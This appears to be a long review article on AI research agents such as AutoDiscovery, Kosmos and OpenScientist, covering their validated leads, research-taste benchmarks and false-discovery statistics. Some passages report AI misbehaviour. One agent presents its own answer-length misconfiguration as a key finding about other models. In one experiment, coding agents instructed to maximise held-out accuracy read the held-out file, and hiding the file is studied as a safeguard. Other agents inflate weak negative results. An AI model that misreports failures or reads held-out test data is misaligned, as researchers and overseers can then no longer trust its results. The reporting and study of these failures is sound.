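AutoDiscovery doesn't need an objective. It ranks its hypotheses by how far the results shift a language model's beliefs. Ai2 reports that people have used it in fields as varied as entomology, cybersecurity and music cognition. Ai2 says the system has tested more than 46,000 hypotheses, but hasn't said how many of the results anyone followed up.

The cancer study does give counts for most of the stages between a hypothesis and a checked lead:

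| Stage | Unguided run | Run with an oncologist's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses generated | 100 | 500 |
| Duplicates removed | 11 | 15 |
| Failed for technical reasons | not reported | 20 |
| Rated more likely true after the analysis | 27 | 108 |
| Shortlisted for follow-up | 0 | 13 |
| Tested in a second dataset | 0 | 1 |

Many of the 108 positive results were things oncologists expected. The result with the highest final belief, that lobular tumours often have alterations in the gene CDH1, is textbook knowledge. Such results suggest that the analyses work, but they don't need further investigation. Of the 13 leads on the shortlist, the team tested only the one about immune genes in lobular tumours. Majumder and colleagues say they lacked the resources to validate every surprising hypothesis and expect some to be wrong.

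Ai2's August 2026 announcement is worded less carefully. It quotes Zachary Reitz, the cancer centre's lead data scientist, as saying that the system's hypotheses "thus far have stood up to rigorous validation", but the accompanying paper documents the validation of only one hypothesis.

Less has been reported about other leads. In February 2026, Ai2 reported that the same cancer centre was testing two more, one about very strong immune responses in melanoma and one about the spread of breast cancer to lymph nodes. The August announcement does not mention either. Hazra's result on how authors with doctorates edit AI-written abstracts appeared in a peer-reviewed paper in November 2025. Ai2 describes her confirmation as independent but does not say whether she recruited new participants or reanalysed data from the original ones, which affects how strong the confirmation is. AutoDiscovery also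 proposed links between productivity at different levels of the food chain on the Gulf of California reefs. Fabio Favoretto, an ecologist there, found the hypotheses useful to evaluate even when some were "less valid", but his comment does not confirm any of them.

In *Edison Analysis*, Yiu (2026) told Edison's data agent to download a well-studied public collection of drug tests on cancer cells, look for biologically relevant patterns, form a hypothesis and test it in another dataset. The collection held 242,036 measurements on 969 cell lines and 286 drugs. The agent noticed that leukaemias and lymphomas are unusually sensitive to drugs that block the BCL family of proteins, which help cells survive. It then found that blood cancers have nearly ten times the BCL2 activity of solid tumours, and that cell lines with more BCL2 activity are more sensitive to the drug venetoclax (a correlation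 of −0.63 between activity and the dose needed).

All of this is correct, and doctors knew it already. Venetoclax is an approved treatment for some blood cancers, as the agent noted. The agent also matched 333 cell lines across the two datasets, so the second wasn't a fresh sample. According to Yiu, Kosmos found the same trend when given the same prompt. Researchers have quite likely already found the strongest pattern in a famous dataset, and an agent that hasn't been told what is known has no reason to avoid it.

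Rediscovering a known result can still show that an agent's methods work, provided the agent didn't remember the answer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that repeating an answer from the training data is not discovery. Kosmos reproduced findings on the wiring of neurons in five species, but the original paper had been online since February 2025. The developers therefore repeated the run with models trained before that date and got the same main results. This is a good control because it rules out memory of that paper, though not of related work that might suggest the same results.

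### OpenScientist and the shuffled labels

*OpenScientist* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) describes a free, open-source agent that ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reports many of the mistakes it made in several trials. The user asks a question and supplies the data, and the agent goes through ten cycles of analysis and literature search for less than $10. The evaluation is not independent, since the team tested its own system and four of its members had also co-written the Kosmos paper.

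In one trial, the agent carried out the analysis plan from a grant application on blood tests for Alzheimer's, using data from 325 people. It took ten runs to identify the same best blood marker as the human analysts. At first the agent read blank cells as zeros, so people with no brain scan counted as having a clear one. It also treated duplicate records as separate people and replaced the study's own cut-off with one from the literature. Each time, people traced the problem and changed the prompt or the data. They could compare the agent's results with a separate human analysis, which the owner of a new dataset would not have.

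In another trial, on gene activity in neurons with tangles, the agent's numbers agreed closely with an expert's (a correlation of 0.983). But its judgement was poorer. It proposed a mechanism that included a gene whose activity differed by only about 1 percent between the two groups of neurons, because that difference was statistically significant. The Kosmos developers describe the same weakness.

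The most informative trial had a negative control. The agent first used 99 samples to propose four hypotheses about how multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, develops. The team then asked it to test them on 162 samples from a different source and on a dataset whose disease-stage labels they had shuffled. Shuffling breaks any connection between genes and disease, so a reliable agent should find almost nothing in that dataset.

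In the real data, the agent found 6,653 differences in gene activity between stages and supported three of the four hypotheses. In the shuffled data, it found 582 differences and, in the main account, supported none of the hypotheses. Roberts and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the agent distinguished true signal from randomised controls. Their discussion is more reliable on this point, and there they concede that some hypotheses remained statistically supported in the randomised data.

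The agent first proposed that the decisive change in the disease comes between two of its early stages. It rejected this hypothesis because the step from healthy cells to the first stage involved more genes (615 against 268). The team calls this a genuine biological insight and cites as support that the shuffled data gave the same ordering (112 genes against 27). But the shuffled data contain no information about disease stages, so this result should have cast doubt on the finding. The ordering probably comes from something else, such as the number of samples in each group.

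The agent noticed that the shuffled dataset had an unusually weak signal, but it advised processing the data differently to "recover biological signal", which the shuffling had removed.

### Runs, months and missing failures

All these accounts have a selection problem, because the developers choose which findings to show. Edison Scientific acknowledges that Kosmos "often goes down rabbit holes" or pursues significant but irrelevant results, and that its staff often run it several times on one objective to sample different lines of research. Repeated runs are a sensible way to use the tool, but they mean that a published finding may be the best of several attempts, and a user who pays for one run should expect less.

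The best-known claim about Kosmos is that one run does about six months of work. This claim comes from two estimates. In the first, Mitchener and colleagues allowed 15 minutes for each paper Kosmos read and two hours for each analysis. An average run read 1,500 papers and did 166 analyses, which would take 375 and 332 hours, or about 4.1 months in total at 174 working hours a month. This estimate counts only the amount of reading and analysis, so a run that did as much with random numbers would also count as 4.1 months.

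The second estimate, 6.14 months, is the average time seven collaborating groups thought the findings would have taken them. This is somewhat better, since a group would presumably not credit months to nonsense. But it still measures effort, and a false finding can take a good scientist as long to produce as a true one. The groups also had an interest in the project. The estimates only roughly doubled between the fifth cycle and the twentieth, so later cycles added less on average than early ones.

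To decide whether to follow up a lead, a scientist needs to know how many leads people have followed up and how many of those failed. Almost nobody publishes these numbers. Suppose two laboratories each report one confirmed lead from an agent, but one checked a single lead and the other checked twenty. Their papers would look the same, but the second laboratory's experience would be a reason to spend far less on the next lead. Even an honest count may not be very informative when it is small. The cancer team's one success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5 percent.

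Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that later experiments have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but they describe the path from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". OpenScientist's developers have taken a step towards a proper count by publishing a summary of every query they ran during testing and the criteria they used to choose the featured ones.

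Protein structure research offers a stricter model, a contest called CASP that scores predictions against structures not yet released. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends that evaluators test AI scientists prospectively in a similar way and report how much human work went into each result. For an agent that explores data, this would mean publishing its full list of leads before anyone checks them, then reporting the outcome of every check and which leads nobody pursued.

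## Whether agents can tell important findings from trivial ones

Publishing every lead and what became of it would show how often agents are right, but it would not help a scientist with 500 new leads choose the five they have time to check. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which groups of agents worked on subjects ranging from a single topic to an entire field. After a few weeks they had produced so many notes, drafts, proofs and programs that reviewing them was expected to take months. The paper also cites a survey of 637 American and British scientists, in which 46 percent of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Agents would be far more useful if they could also pick out the leads most worth checking.

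Sorting important findings from trivial ones takes three abilities that people tend to lump together as "research taste": choosing an informative next test, recognising which result matters, and knowing when a result is good enough to report. *TastyBench* draws a similar line between designing experiments and analysing their results. In the breast cancer study, the informative next test was to look for the immune-gene difference in METABRIC. Recognising what mattered meant preferring that difference to the CDH1 result, which oncologists already knew. Knowing when to report meant deciding whether two p-values just above 0.03 were good enough. People made all of these choices, though AutoDiscovery's surprise score had narrowed the list. An agent could be good at one of the three and bad at the others, and the evidence suggests that agents are roughly this uneven.

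### Choosing the next test

Agents are now very good at telling important findings from trivial ones when they have a score to improve. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. It splits the work between two agents to separate judgement from coding skill. The model under test only describes experiments in words and interprets the results. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and sends back a report. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

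Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The experts had the same coding agent and budget, and could not use AI to design their experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. If that expert needed 40 hours to reach some score and a model needed 20, the model is twice as efficient.

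Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This is equivalent to matching the expert's final result after about 17 of the 40 hours. The model refused one task, so the estimate is based on seven tasks. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

Telling important findings from trivial ones depends partly on predicting what an experiment will show, since a predictable result teaches a researcher little. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier experiments from the same attempt. They measured each error relative to how much scores usually changed between experiments. Always guessing the latest score gave an error of 0.61, and random variation in training keeps the error from falling below 0.21. Models have closed about half the gap between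 those two errors.

Another model compared 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature and found no fundamentally new component in any of them. Most of the successful ones combined known methods. The experts' submissions had no fundamentally new components either. This is encouraging for data exploration, where following up a pattern usually takes a sensible choice of standard analyses.

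### Recognising which result matters

Even in TasteVal, the experts were better at judging whether a result meant anything. If repeating a training run with only a different random starting point moves the score by half a point, a 0.3-point gain from some other change could be chance. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single gain smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

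Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In the research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings, reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

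That preference is a serious problem for any agent that grades its own leads, as most do. Epoch's standard comes from one organisation and partly reflects its house style, but style does not easily explain a preference for worse work.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from an earlier round of the same testing. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An agent analysing pneumonia records would make a similar mistake if it reported missing pulse readings as a finding about the patients.

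Comparing research proposals tests judgment of importance more directly, because nobody has run the experiments yet. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from AI safety researchers' preferences between pairs of proposals. At first, the researchers' scores agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. Anthropic had them discuss their scores and kept the 92 pairs they felt sure about. It estimates that a human researcher would agree with these answers 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60 percent of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48 percent at low effort. With only 92 pairs, even 60 percent is hard to distinguish from guessing.

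### What 936 agent studies contributed

The largest body of agent-written research comes from a project led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, which runs a platform for discussing preprints. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the project in detail. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents belonging to 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

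In one of the team's two measures of novelty, two Gemini models rated 202 of the agents' studies and a matched set of human preprints on a ten-point scale, without seeing who wrote them. The agents' studies scored about two points higher on rigour and on how well the claims fitted the evidence, but the human papers scored 0.39 points higher on novelty and 0.30 higher on significance. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which ran a structured process for replicating results.

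A gap of 0.39 from these judges is weak evidence either way. The judges were given only text, and when the same project tested 21 text-only judging set-ups with scrambled text, every one failed. AI judges may also favour AI ideas. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), an AI judge rated hypotheses for 5,000 research puzzles and scored the AI-written ones as substantially more novel than the scientists' own. According to the paper, this result documents a tendency of the judges and does not show that the AI hypotheses were more novel. If the Gemini judges share this tendency, the real gap is wider than 0.39.

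The other comparison used specific criteria rather than an overall impression. It covered the agents' 125 core studies and 166 papers from major conferences, all on continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without erasing old ones. Work counted as novel if it introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting. By that definition, 90 percent of the human papers were novel, compared with 20 percent of the agents' studies. Human papers also proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method in 76 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for the agents' studies.

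Some of this difference comes from selection. Conference committees had already chosen the human papers, partly for novelty, while nobody had filtered the agents' studies in the same way. The agents' community also gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, which conferences rarely do. But Maier reports that when agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed problems in tests the agents had built themselves.

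For a scientist looking for leads, a sound diagnosis may be enough. More worryingly, when the team showed agents each other's scores, the agents crowded around an early leader and explored less. Agents that share results while searching one dataset could converge on its most obvious pattern in the same way.

### Knowing when a result is good enough

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with *shadow evaluations*. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written the paper to review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent could neither remember the answer nor look it up. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when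 a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own reasoning and further credit for graphics processors. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five ways in which the agents failed:

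1. They judged poorly what publishable research requires. They tested ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic data, then presented weak negative results as substantial findings.
2. They did not respond creatively to criticism. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, and the agents answered by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
3. They did not backtrack from dead ends. The agent working on tables discarded six approaches in fourteen hours, and spent the remaining hundred or so defending the conclusion that nothing would work.
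4. They used their resources badly. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
5. They drifted away from their instructions. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance over fifteen rounds of revision, so the agents had plenty of warning. But the set-up required the agents to submit a paper, so it cannot show whether they would have held back a weak result if they could. Similarly, when an agent has to return a ranked list of leads, something will always be at the top, even if every lead is weak.

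One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected most strongly to the agent concluding from a few failed attempts that no attempt could succeed, which he called "a huge leap". The 936 agents often made the same mistake. Of their 552 abstracts that reported finding no effect, 68 percent treated a non-significant result as proof that there was none. This error matters a great deal for agents that explore data, because most of AutoDiscovery's surprises are effects that failed to appear.

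The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers had answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, much of it on testing hypotheses, and its paper had most of the same faults.

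This test also set a much higher standard than a lead has to meet, because a conference paper has to settle its question and a lead only has to justify the next check. The reviewers thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, and each agent's paper contained minor findings that interested them. A scientist who wanted only leads might have been fairly satisfied.

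### Why the results differ so much

Differences between the models explain little of the gap in results. Claude Opus 4.8 was close to a leading expert in TasteVal, at 0.84 times the efficiency of the best expert attempts, but it also produced both rejected papers, which were far below publishable quality.

A better explanation is that TasteVal gave the models a score after every experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this mattered by hiding the score, and the way it was calculated, on four of the tasks:

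| Model | Efficiency with the score visible | Efficiency with the score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

When the score was hidden from the models, their efficiency fell by half or more. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see the score, so the hidden-score figures understate how well the models would compare with experts working under the same conditions. The drops are still consistent with the rest of the evidence, including Hong and colleagues' finding that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that called for judgement.

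A measurable goal is not always enough, however. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique that would match the gains from a technique in a recent paper the models had never seen. Progress was measurable and the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but the best agent reached 15 percent of the human technique's gains. Agents seem to do best when they have a score and can improve it by combining existing methods.

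An agent exploring a data table can optimise many numbers, such as p-values, effect sizes or surprise, but none of them measures whether a pattern is worth investigating. That also depends on how valuable the finding would be and how much work it would take to check. Choosing among leads is therefore more like the shadow evaluations. Working out how to check a lead that a scientist has already picked is more like TasteVal, because the question is narrow and the data can answer it. On this evidence, it makes sense for people to choose the leads and agents to design the checks.

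### Is judgement catching up?

That division may not last. In TasteVal, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a personal blog post, cites Anthropic figures from real research sessions in which Claude Opus 4.7 proposed a better next step than the human researcher in 50 percent of cases, and Claude Mythos did so in 60 percent.

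The hidden-score experiment supports this view better than either of those trends does. Opus 5.0 was about eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 when the score was visible and about nine times as efficient when it was hidden, so the improvement didn't depend on having a score to follow. Opus 5.0 was also better at building a substitute for the score. It often assembled its own test from public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden one, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

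These gains are all in choosing the next test. There is much less sign that agents are getting better at recognising what matters or knowing when to stop. The best score in Epoch's testing rose from 65 percent in October to 82 percent in November, though the two rounds may not be comparable. Those scores are averages over all kinds of work, and the models in the later round were still poor at picking out key findings. Even in TasteVal, the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how quickly they reached them, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

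These abilities may also improve more slowly, because developers can train a model on anything they can score automatically, and nobody has a reliable automatic score for importance. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a dependable AI judge of research quality could change this quickly. Their AI reviewers rejected both bad papers, but the researchers had no good paper for comparison, so they could not tell whether the reviewers were recognising quality or would have rejected anything.

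### Biology, physics and other fields

Most of this evidence comes from machine-learning research, where an experiment is a program that finishes in hours and usually produces a number. A biology experiment may take months, and its data are affected by quirks of the instruments and patients. Agents' judgement could easily be worse in such fields, where they have less written guidance on what a strange value means. It could also look better, because machine-learning conferences prize new methods, while a biologist may value a plain fact about tumours. A count of new methods and benchmarks would therefore undervalue much good biology.

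When the goal is measurable, success does seem to carry over to other data. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) had teams of agents develop a method for predicting how mutations affect binding between proteins. Without further changes, the method beat the best earlier one by 6.5 percent across 217 sets of protein measurements, scored on how closely the predicted rankings matched the measured ones.

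Evidence on open judgement in other sciences is much thinner. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes agents that developed three studies in cognitive science, ran them with human participants and wrote them up. The researchers knew of no objective test for the quality of a manuscript, so they relied on structured expert review. Kirgis and colleagues mention a parallel project in the natural sciences, by Ahmed and colleagues, in which specialists compare agents' papers with published originals. Because the originals are already published, it is harder to rule out that an agent has seen the answer.

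Scientists' ratings of actual leads are consistent with the machine-learning results. The cancer team found nothing clinically useful in AutoDiscovery's unguided run, and the experts who checked Kosmos's reports found its interpretations much less accurate than its data analyses.

Nobody seems to have run the most direct test, which would be to give biologists or physicists an unlabelled mixture of leads from an agent and from human analysts of the same dataset, and ask which ones they would spend a week investigating.

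## How testing many hypotheses produces false leads

An agent that tests hundreds of hypotheses will report quite a few flukes, and a scientist who spends a week following one up loses that week. Suppose an agent tests 500 hypotheses, of which 25 (5 percent) are true. Suppose also that its tests detect 80 percent of true effects (a *power* of 80 percent), and that it reports every result with a p-value under 0.05. It will report about 20 of the 25 true hypotheses. It will also report about 24 of the 475 false ones, because a p-value falls below 0.05 one time in twenty when there is no effect. Only about 45 percent of its 44 leads are real.

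If just 1 percent of the hypotheses are true, the agent reports 4 true leads and about 25 false ones, so about 14 percent of its leads are real. All of these leads, true and false, are statistically significant.

A significant result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by the test's power divided by the significance threshold, which here is 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16. Odds of 1 to 19 become 16 to 19, so 46 percent of significant results are real leads. At 20 percent power, the multiplier is only 4 and the share falls to 17 percent.

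Nobody knows what proportion of an agent's hypotheses are true in a real dataset. If half of them are, 94 percent of the significant results are real. But an agent would reach that proportion mostly by proposing relationships that any specialist would expect, and those are the least worth investigating.

### Surprising results are wrong more often

If a model's expectations are any good, a search that rewards surprise, such as AutoDiscovery's, lowers the share of results that are correct. Suppose a model expects 100 hypotheses to be true, and 90 of them are. It expects another 100 to be false, and 10 of those are true after all. With the same power and threshold as before, the average results are:

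| Model expected | Test showed | Results | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An effect | An effect | 72.5 | 72 | 99% |
| No effect | No effect | 87.5 | 85.5 | 98% |
| No effect | An effect | 12.5 | 8 | 64% |
| An effect | No effect | 27.5 | 9.5 | 35% |

Across all 200 hypotheses, 88 percent of the results are correct, but among the 40 surprising ones the figure is 44 percent. Results are correct least often when an expected effect fails to appear, and most of AutoDiscovery's surprising results are of this kind.

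This is only arithmetic, and nobody seems to have measured how often an agent's surprising findings fail compared with its unsurprising ones. Agarwal and colleagues checked that AutoDiscovery's experiments and code were sound, but did not test whether its surprising findings held up in new data. The effect also disappears if the model's expectations are no better than guesses. And a correct surprising result is usually more valuable than a correct unsurprising one, so a 44 percent chance of being right may be enough to justify investigating it.

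### Stricter thresholds

The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 500 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0001. The chance of even one false lead in the whole run is then at most 5 percent, because it can't exceed the sum of the 500 individual chances.

With a stricter threshold, the agent misses more true effects. A test with 80 percent power at a threshold of 0.05 has only about 14 percent power at 0.0001, so the agent would report three or four of the 25 true effects.

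In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a milder goal. Their method limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported findings that are false. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a limit, which is its rank times the target rate, divided by the number of tests. It then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and reports that result and every result with a smaller p-value. Here are five p-values with a target rate of 5 percent:

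| p-value | Limit | No correction | Benjamini-Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | Report | Report | Report |
| 0.015 | 0.02 | Report | Report | – |
| 0.029 | 0.03 | Report | Report | – |
| 0.045 | 0.04 | Report | – | – |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | – | – | – |

The limits come from estimating how many false results each cutoff lets through. If none of the five effects were real, a cutoff of 0.029 would let through 5 × 0.029, or 0.145, false results on average. That is 4.8 percent of the three results reported, which is within the target. A cutoff of 0.045 would let through 0.225 on average, or 5.6 percent of the four reported, which is above the target.

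The method can report a result whose p-value exceeds its own limit. If the second p-value were 0.025, it would be over its limit of 0.02, but the method would still report it because the third p-value, 0.029, is within its limit.

In the run of 500 hypotheses with 25 true effects, the corrections would work out roughly as follows, if the tests are independent and the true effects are all equally strong:

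| Rule | Cutoff | True leads | False leads | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 20 | 24 | 46% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 20 percent | 0.0066 | 13 | 3 | 81% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 5 percent | 0.00075 | 7 | 0.4 | 95% |
| Bonferroni | 0.0001 | 3.5 | 0.05 | 99% |

A false discovery rate of 20 percent seems sensible for a list of leads, though it would be lax for a published claim. It removes nearly nine-tenths of the false leads and about a third of the true ones.

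Corrections of this kind don't help when expected effects fail to appear, and stricter thresholds make the problem worse because tests then miss more real effects. In the example of the model's expectations, tests with a threshold of 0.0001 would miss 78 of the 90 expected effects that are real, and only about one in nine surprising findings of "no effect" would be right. Checking those findings requires more data.

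Strict thresholds also require very precise p-values. Many tests estimate a p-value by shuffling the data and counting how often the shuffled data give a result as extreme as the real one. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002, which is too large to pass a threshold of 0.0001. *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (Perets and Mannor, 2026) cites guidelines that call for about 10,000 reference samples per hypothesis when a researcher tests 1,000 hypotheses at a false discovery rate of 5 percent, or about ten million samples in all.

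### Budgets for an unknown number of tests

The Benjamini-Hochberg method needs every p-value before it can determine which results count as discoveries. This suits AutoDiscovery, which stops after a set number of hypotheses. But Kosmos stops when it judges that it has met its objective, so nobody knows in advance how many tests it will run. *Online* methods decide on each result as it arrives. Each test uses up part of the permitted error, and each discovery restores some of it.

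Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, uses an online method called LORD. Its threshold for test number *t* is

γ(*t*) × *W* + (α − *W*) × [sum of γ(*t* − *s*) over all earlier discoveries *s*].

Here α is the target false discovery rate, *W* is the starting budget, and γ is a list of weights that shrink over time and add up to no more than 1. In Sargsyan's illustration α is 0.05 and *W* is 0.005. The first weight is about 0.054, so the first threshold is 0.00027, and a p-value of 0.00009 passes. That discovery raises the second threshold to about 0.0025. The second p-value, 0.048, would have passed the usual 0.05 threshold but fails here, so the third threshold drops to about 0.0006. The thresholds keep falling until the agent makes another discovery.

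The formula was already known. Sargsyan's contribution is a design that ensures it is applied, because an agent that writes its own code can leave out a correction. The program that directs the agent has a single command that both tests a hypothesis and updates the error budget, and code that does one without the other will not compile.

Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 10 percent were true, and averaged 100 runs. With a fixed threshold of 0.05, the agent reported about 128 true leads (64 percent of the true effects) and 90 false ones (41 percent of its leads). With the LORD correction, it reported about 58 true leads (29 percent of the true effects) and fewer than one false one (1.1 percent of its leads). The correction removed nearly all the false leads but also lost about 70 true ones. It was much stricter than its target of 5 percent false leads required, so a milder correction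 could have kept some of those 70.

Keeping to an error budget does not reliably limit false leads if the p-values are wrong. Sargsyan had the system test five changes to a program that classifies wines. One common test, which treats overlapping slices of the data as if they were independent, gave three of the changes p-values below 0.0001, and all three passed LORD's thresholds. A valid test gave those three changes p-values of 0.125, 0.25 and 1.0. When there was no difference, the faulty test still returned a p-value below 0.05 in 37 percent of trials. At that rate, the run of 500 hypotheses would produce 176 false leads alongside its 20 true ones.

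### Data the agent has not seen

Another remedy is to test each lead once on *held-out data*, which the agent did not use to find it. If a second dataset is as informative as the first, about 16 of the 20 true leads and about one of the 24 false ones would pass a test at the 0.05 significance level. The share of leads that are true would rise from 46 to 93 percent.

Splitting a single dataset works less well because each half has less power. If the whole table gives 80 percent power, half of it gives about 51 percent. An agent that required a p-value under 0.05 in both halves would report about six true leads and one false one. The Benjamini-Hochberg method at 20 percent would find twice as many true leads in the undivided table. Unlike that method, held-out data also protect against an agent that tried several analyses and kept the best.

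That protection ends once the agent starts to learn from the held-out results. Suppose a table has 100 columns of random numbers and an outcome, and the agent holds out 1,000 rows. It uses those rows only to check whether each column is positively or negatively related to the outcome. Then it reverses the sign of the negative columns, adds all 100 together, and tests the total on the same rows. Each column's correlation with the outcome is typically about 0.025 in size, purely by chance, but the total has a correlation of about 0.25. Its p-value would be less than one in a trillion, yet on new data the correlation would be about zero.

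Real agents do a subtler version of this whenever they use one result to choose the next hypothesis. Even DiscoPER does it, although it tests each hypothesis only once on held-out data. Sargsyan proposes giving each hypothesis its own portion of the held-out data, fixed before any testing begins. This is safe but leaves little data for each test, since 500 hypotheses sharing 10,000 rows would get 20 rows each. Sargsyan also mentions a "reusable holdout", which adds random noise to the results it returns so that an agent can consult the same data many times without learning too much about them.

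An agent could also read the held-out file. Sargsyan asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write analysis code 50 times on each of two datasets, with instructions that rewarded only accuracy on the held-out data and told the model to load any such data it could find. Every working program read the file. When the operating system hid the file, no program could read it. With ordinary instructions, the model never tried to read it, although it knew where the file was. These results show that hiding the file works, but they give little evidence of how often agents cheat without being told to. Sargsyan's current release does not yet turn this protection on.

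Withholding data from an agent doesn't remove what its language model learned in training. The cancer team used METABRIC to test its lead about lobular tumours, but a 2018 paper on the same question had already analysed that dataset. If the model behind AutoDiscovery had been trained on that paper, the hypothesis may have come partly from the data that later confirmed it. A patient dataset that nobody had published on would have been a cleaner test.

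### Repeated attempts at refutation

Some hypotheses are too broad for one test. For example, evidence that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein, could appear in many kinds of data. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe POPPER, a system that tests such a hypothesis in several ways and combines the results. They named it after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that science advances by trying to refute ideas. POPPER tries to refute the *null hypothesis*, the claim that there is no relationship.

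One agent predicts something that must be true if the null hypothesis is true. If ZAP70 had nothing to do with interleukin-2, for example, its activity should not rise and fall with that of related genes across the body's tissues. The agent sees only the names and descriptions of the tables and columns, so it cannot choose a test based on how promising the data look. A language model then judges whether the prediction follows from the null hypothesis, and discards it if it doesn't. A second agent writes and runs the code, which returns a p-value.

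POPPER converts each p-value into an *e-value*, which works like the payout on a fair bet against the null hypothesis. In the published example, the payout for each unit staked is 1 ÷ (2√*p*), so a p-value of 1 halves the stake and a p-value of 0.0088 multiplies it by 5.3. POPPER stakes the whole payout on the next test, so the e-values multiply. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that a stake of 1 ever grows to 10 is at most one in ten. POPPER accepts a hypothesis when the total reaches 10, so its false-positive rate is at most 10 percent. This limit holds no matter when the agent stops testing. An analyst who keeps running ordinary tests until one gives a p-value below 0.05 has no such guarantee.

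For ZAP70, the first test gave a p-value of 1 and cut the total to 0.5. The second gave 0.0088 and raised it to 2.7. The third gave no p-value. The fourth, on rare variants of the gene, gave 0.00047 and raised the total to 31. That total seems to count the third test as a p-value of 1.

Huang and colleagues tried POPPER on published findings from *DiscoveryBench* and on genes that laboratory screens had linked to interleukin-2. They made false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data. All the methods in this table ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and the target was to accept no more than 10 percent of false hypotheses:

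| Method | Published findings: false accepted | Published findings: true accepted | Interleukin-2: false accepted | Interleukin-2: true accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10% | 64% | 8% | 58% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13% | 61% | 34% | 90% |
| POPPER with an older way of combining p-values | 31% | 74% | 26% | 80% |
| Ordinary coding agent | 8% | 38% | 0% | 1% |

Nine computational biologists tested the interleukin-2 hypotheses about as well as POPPER did, but took nearly ten times as long. With so few people, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference in accuracy.

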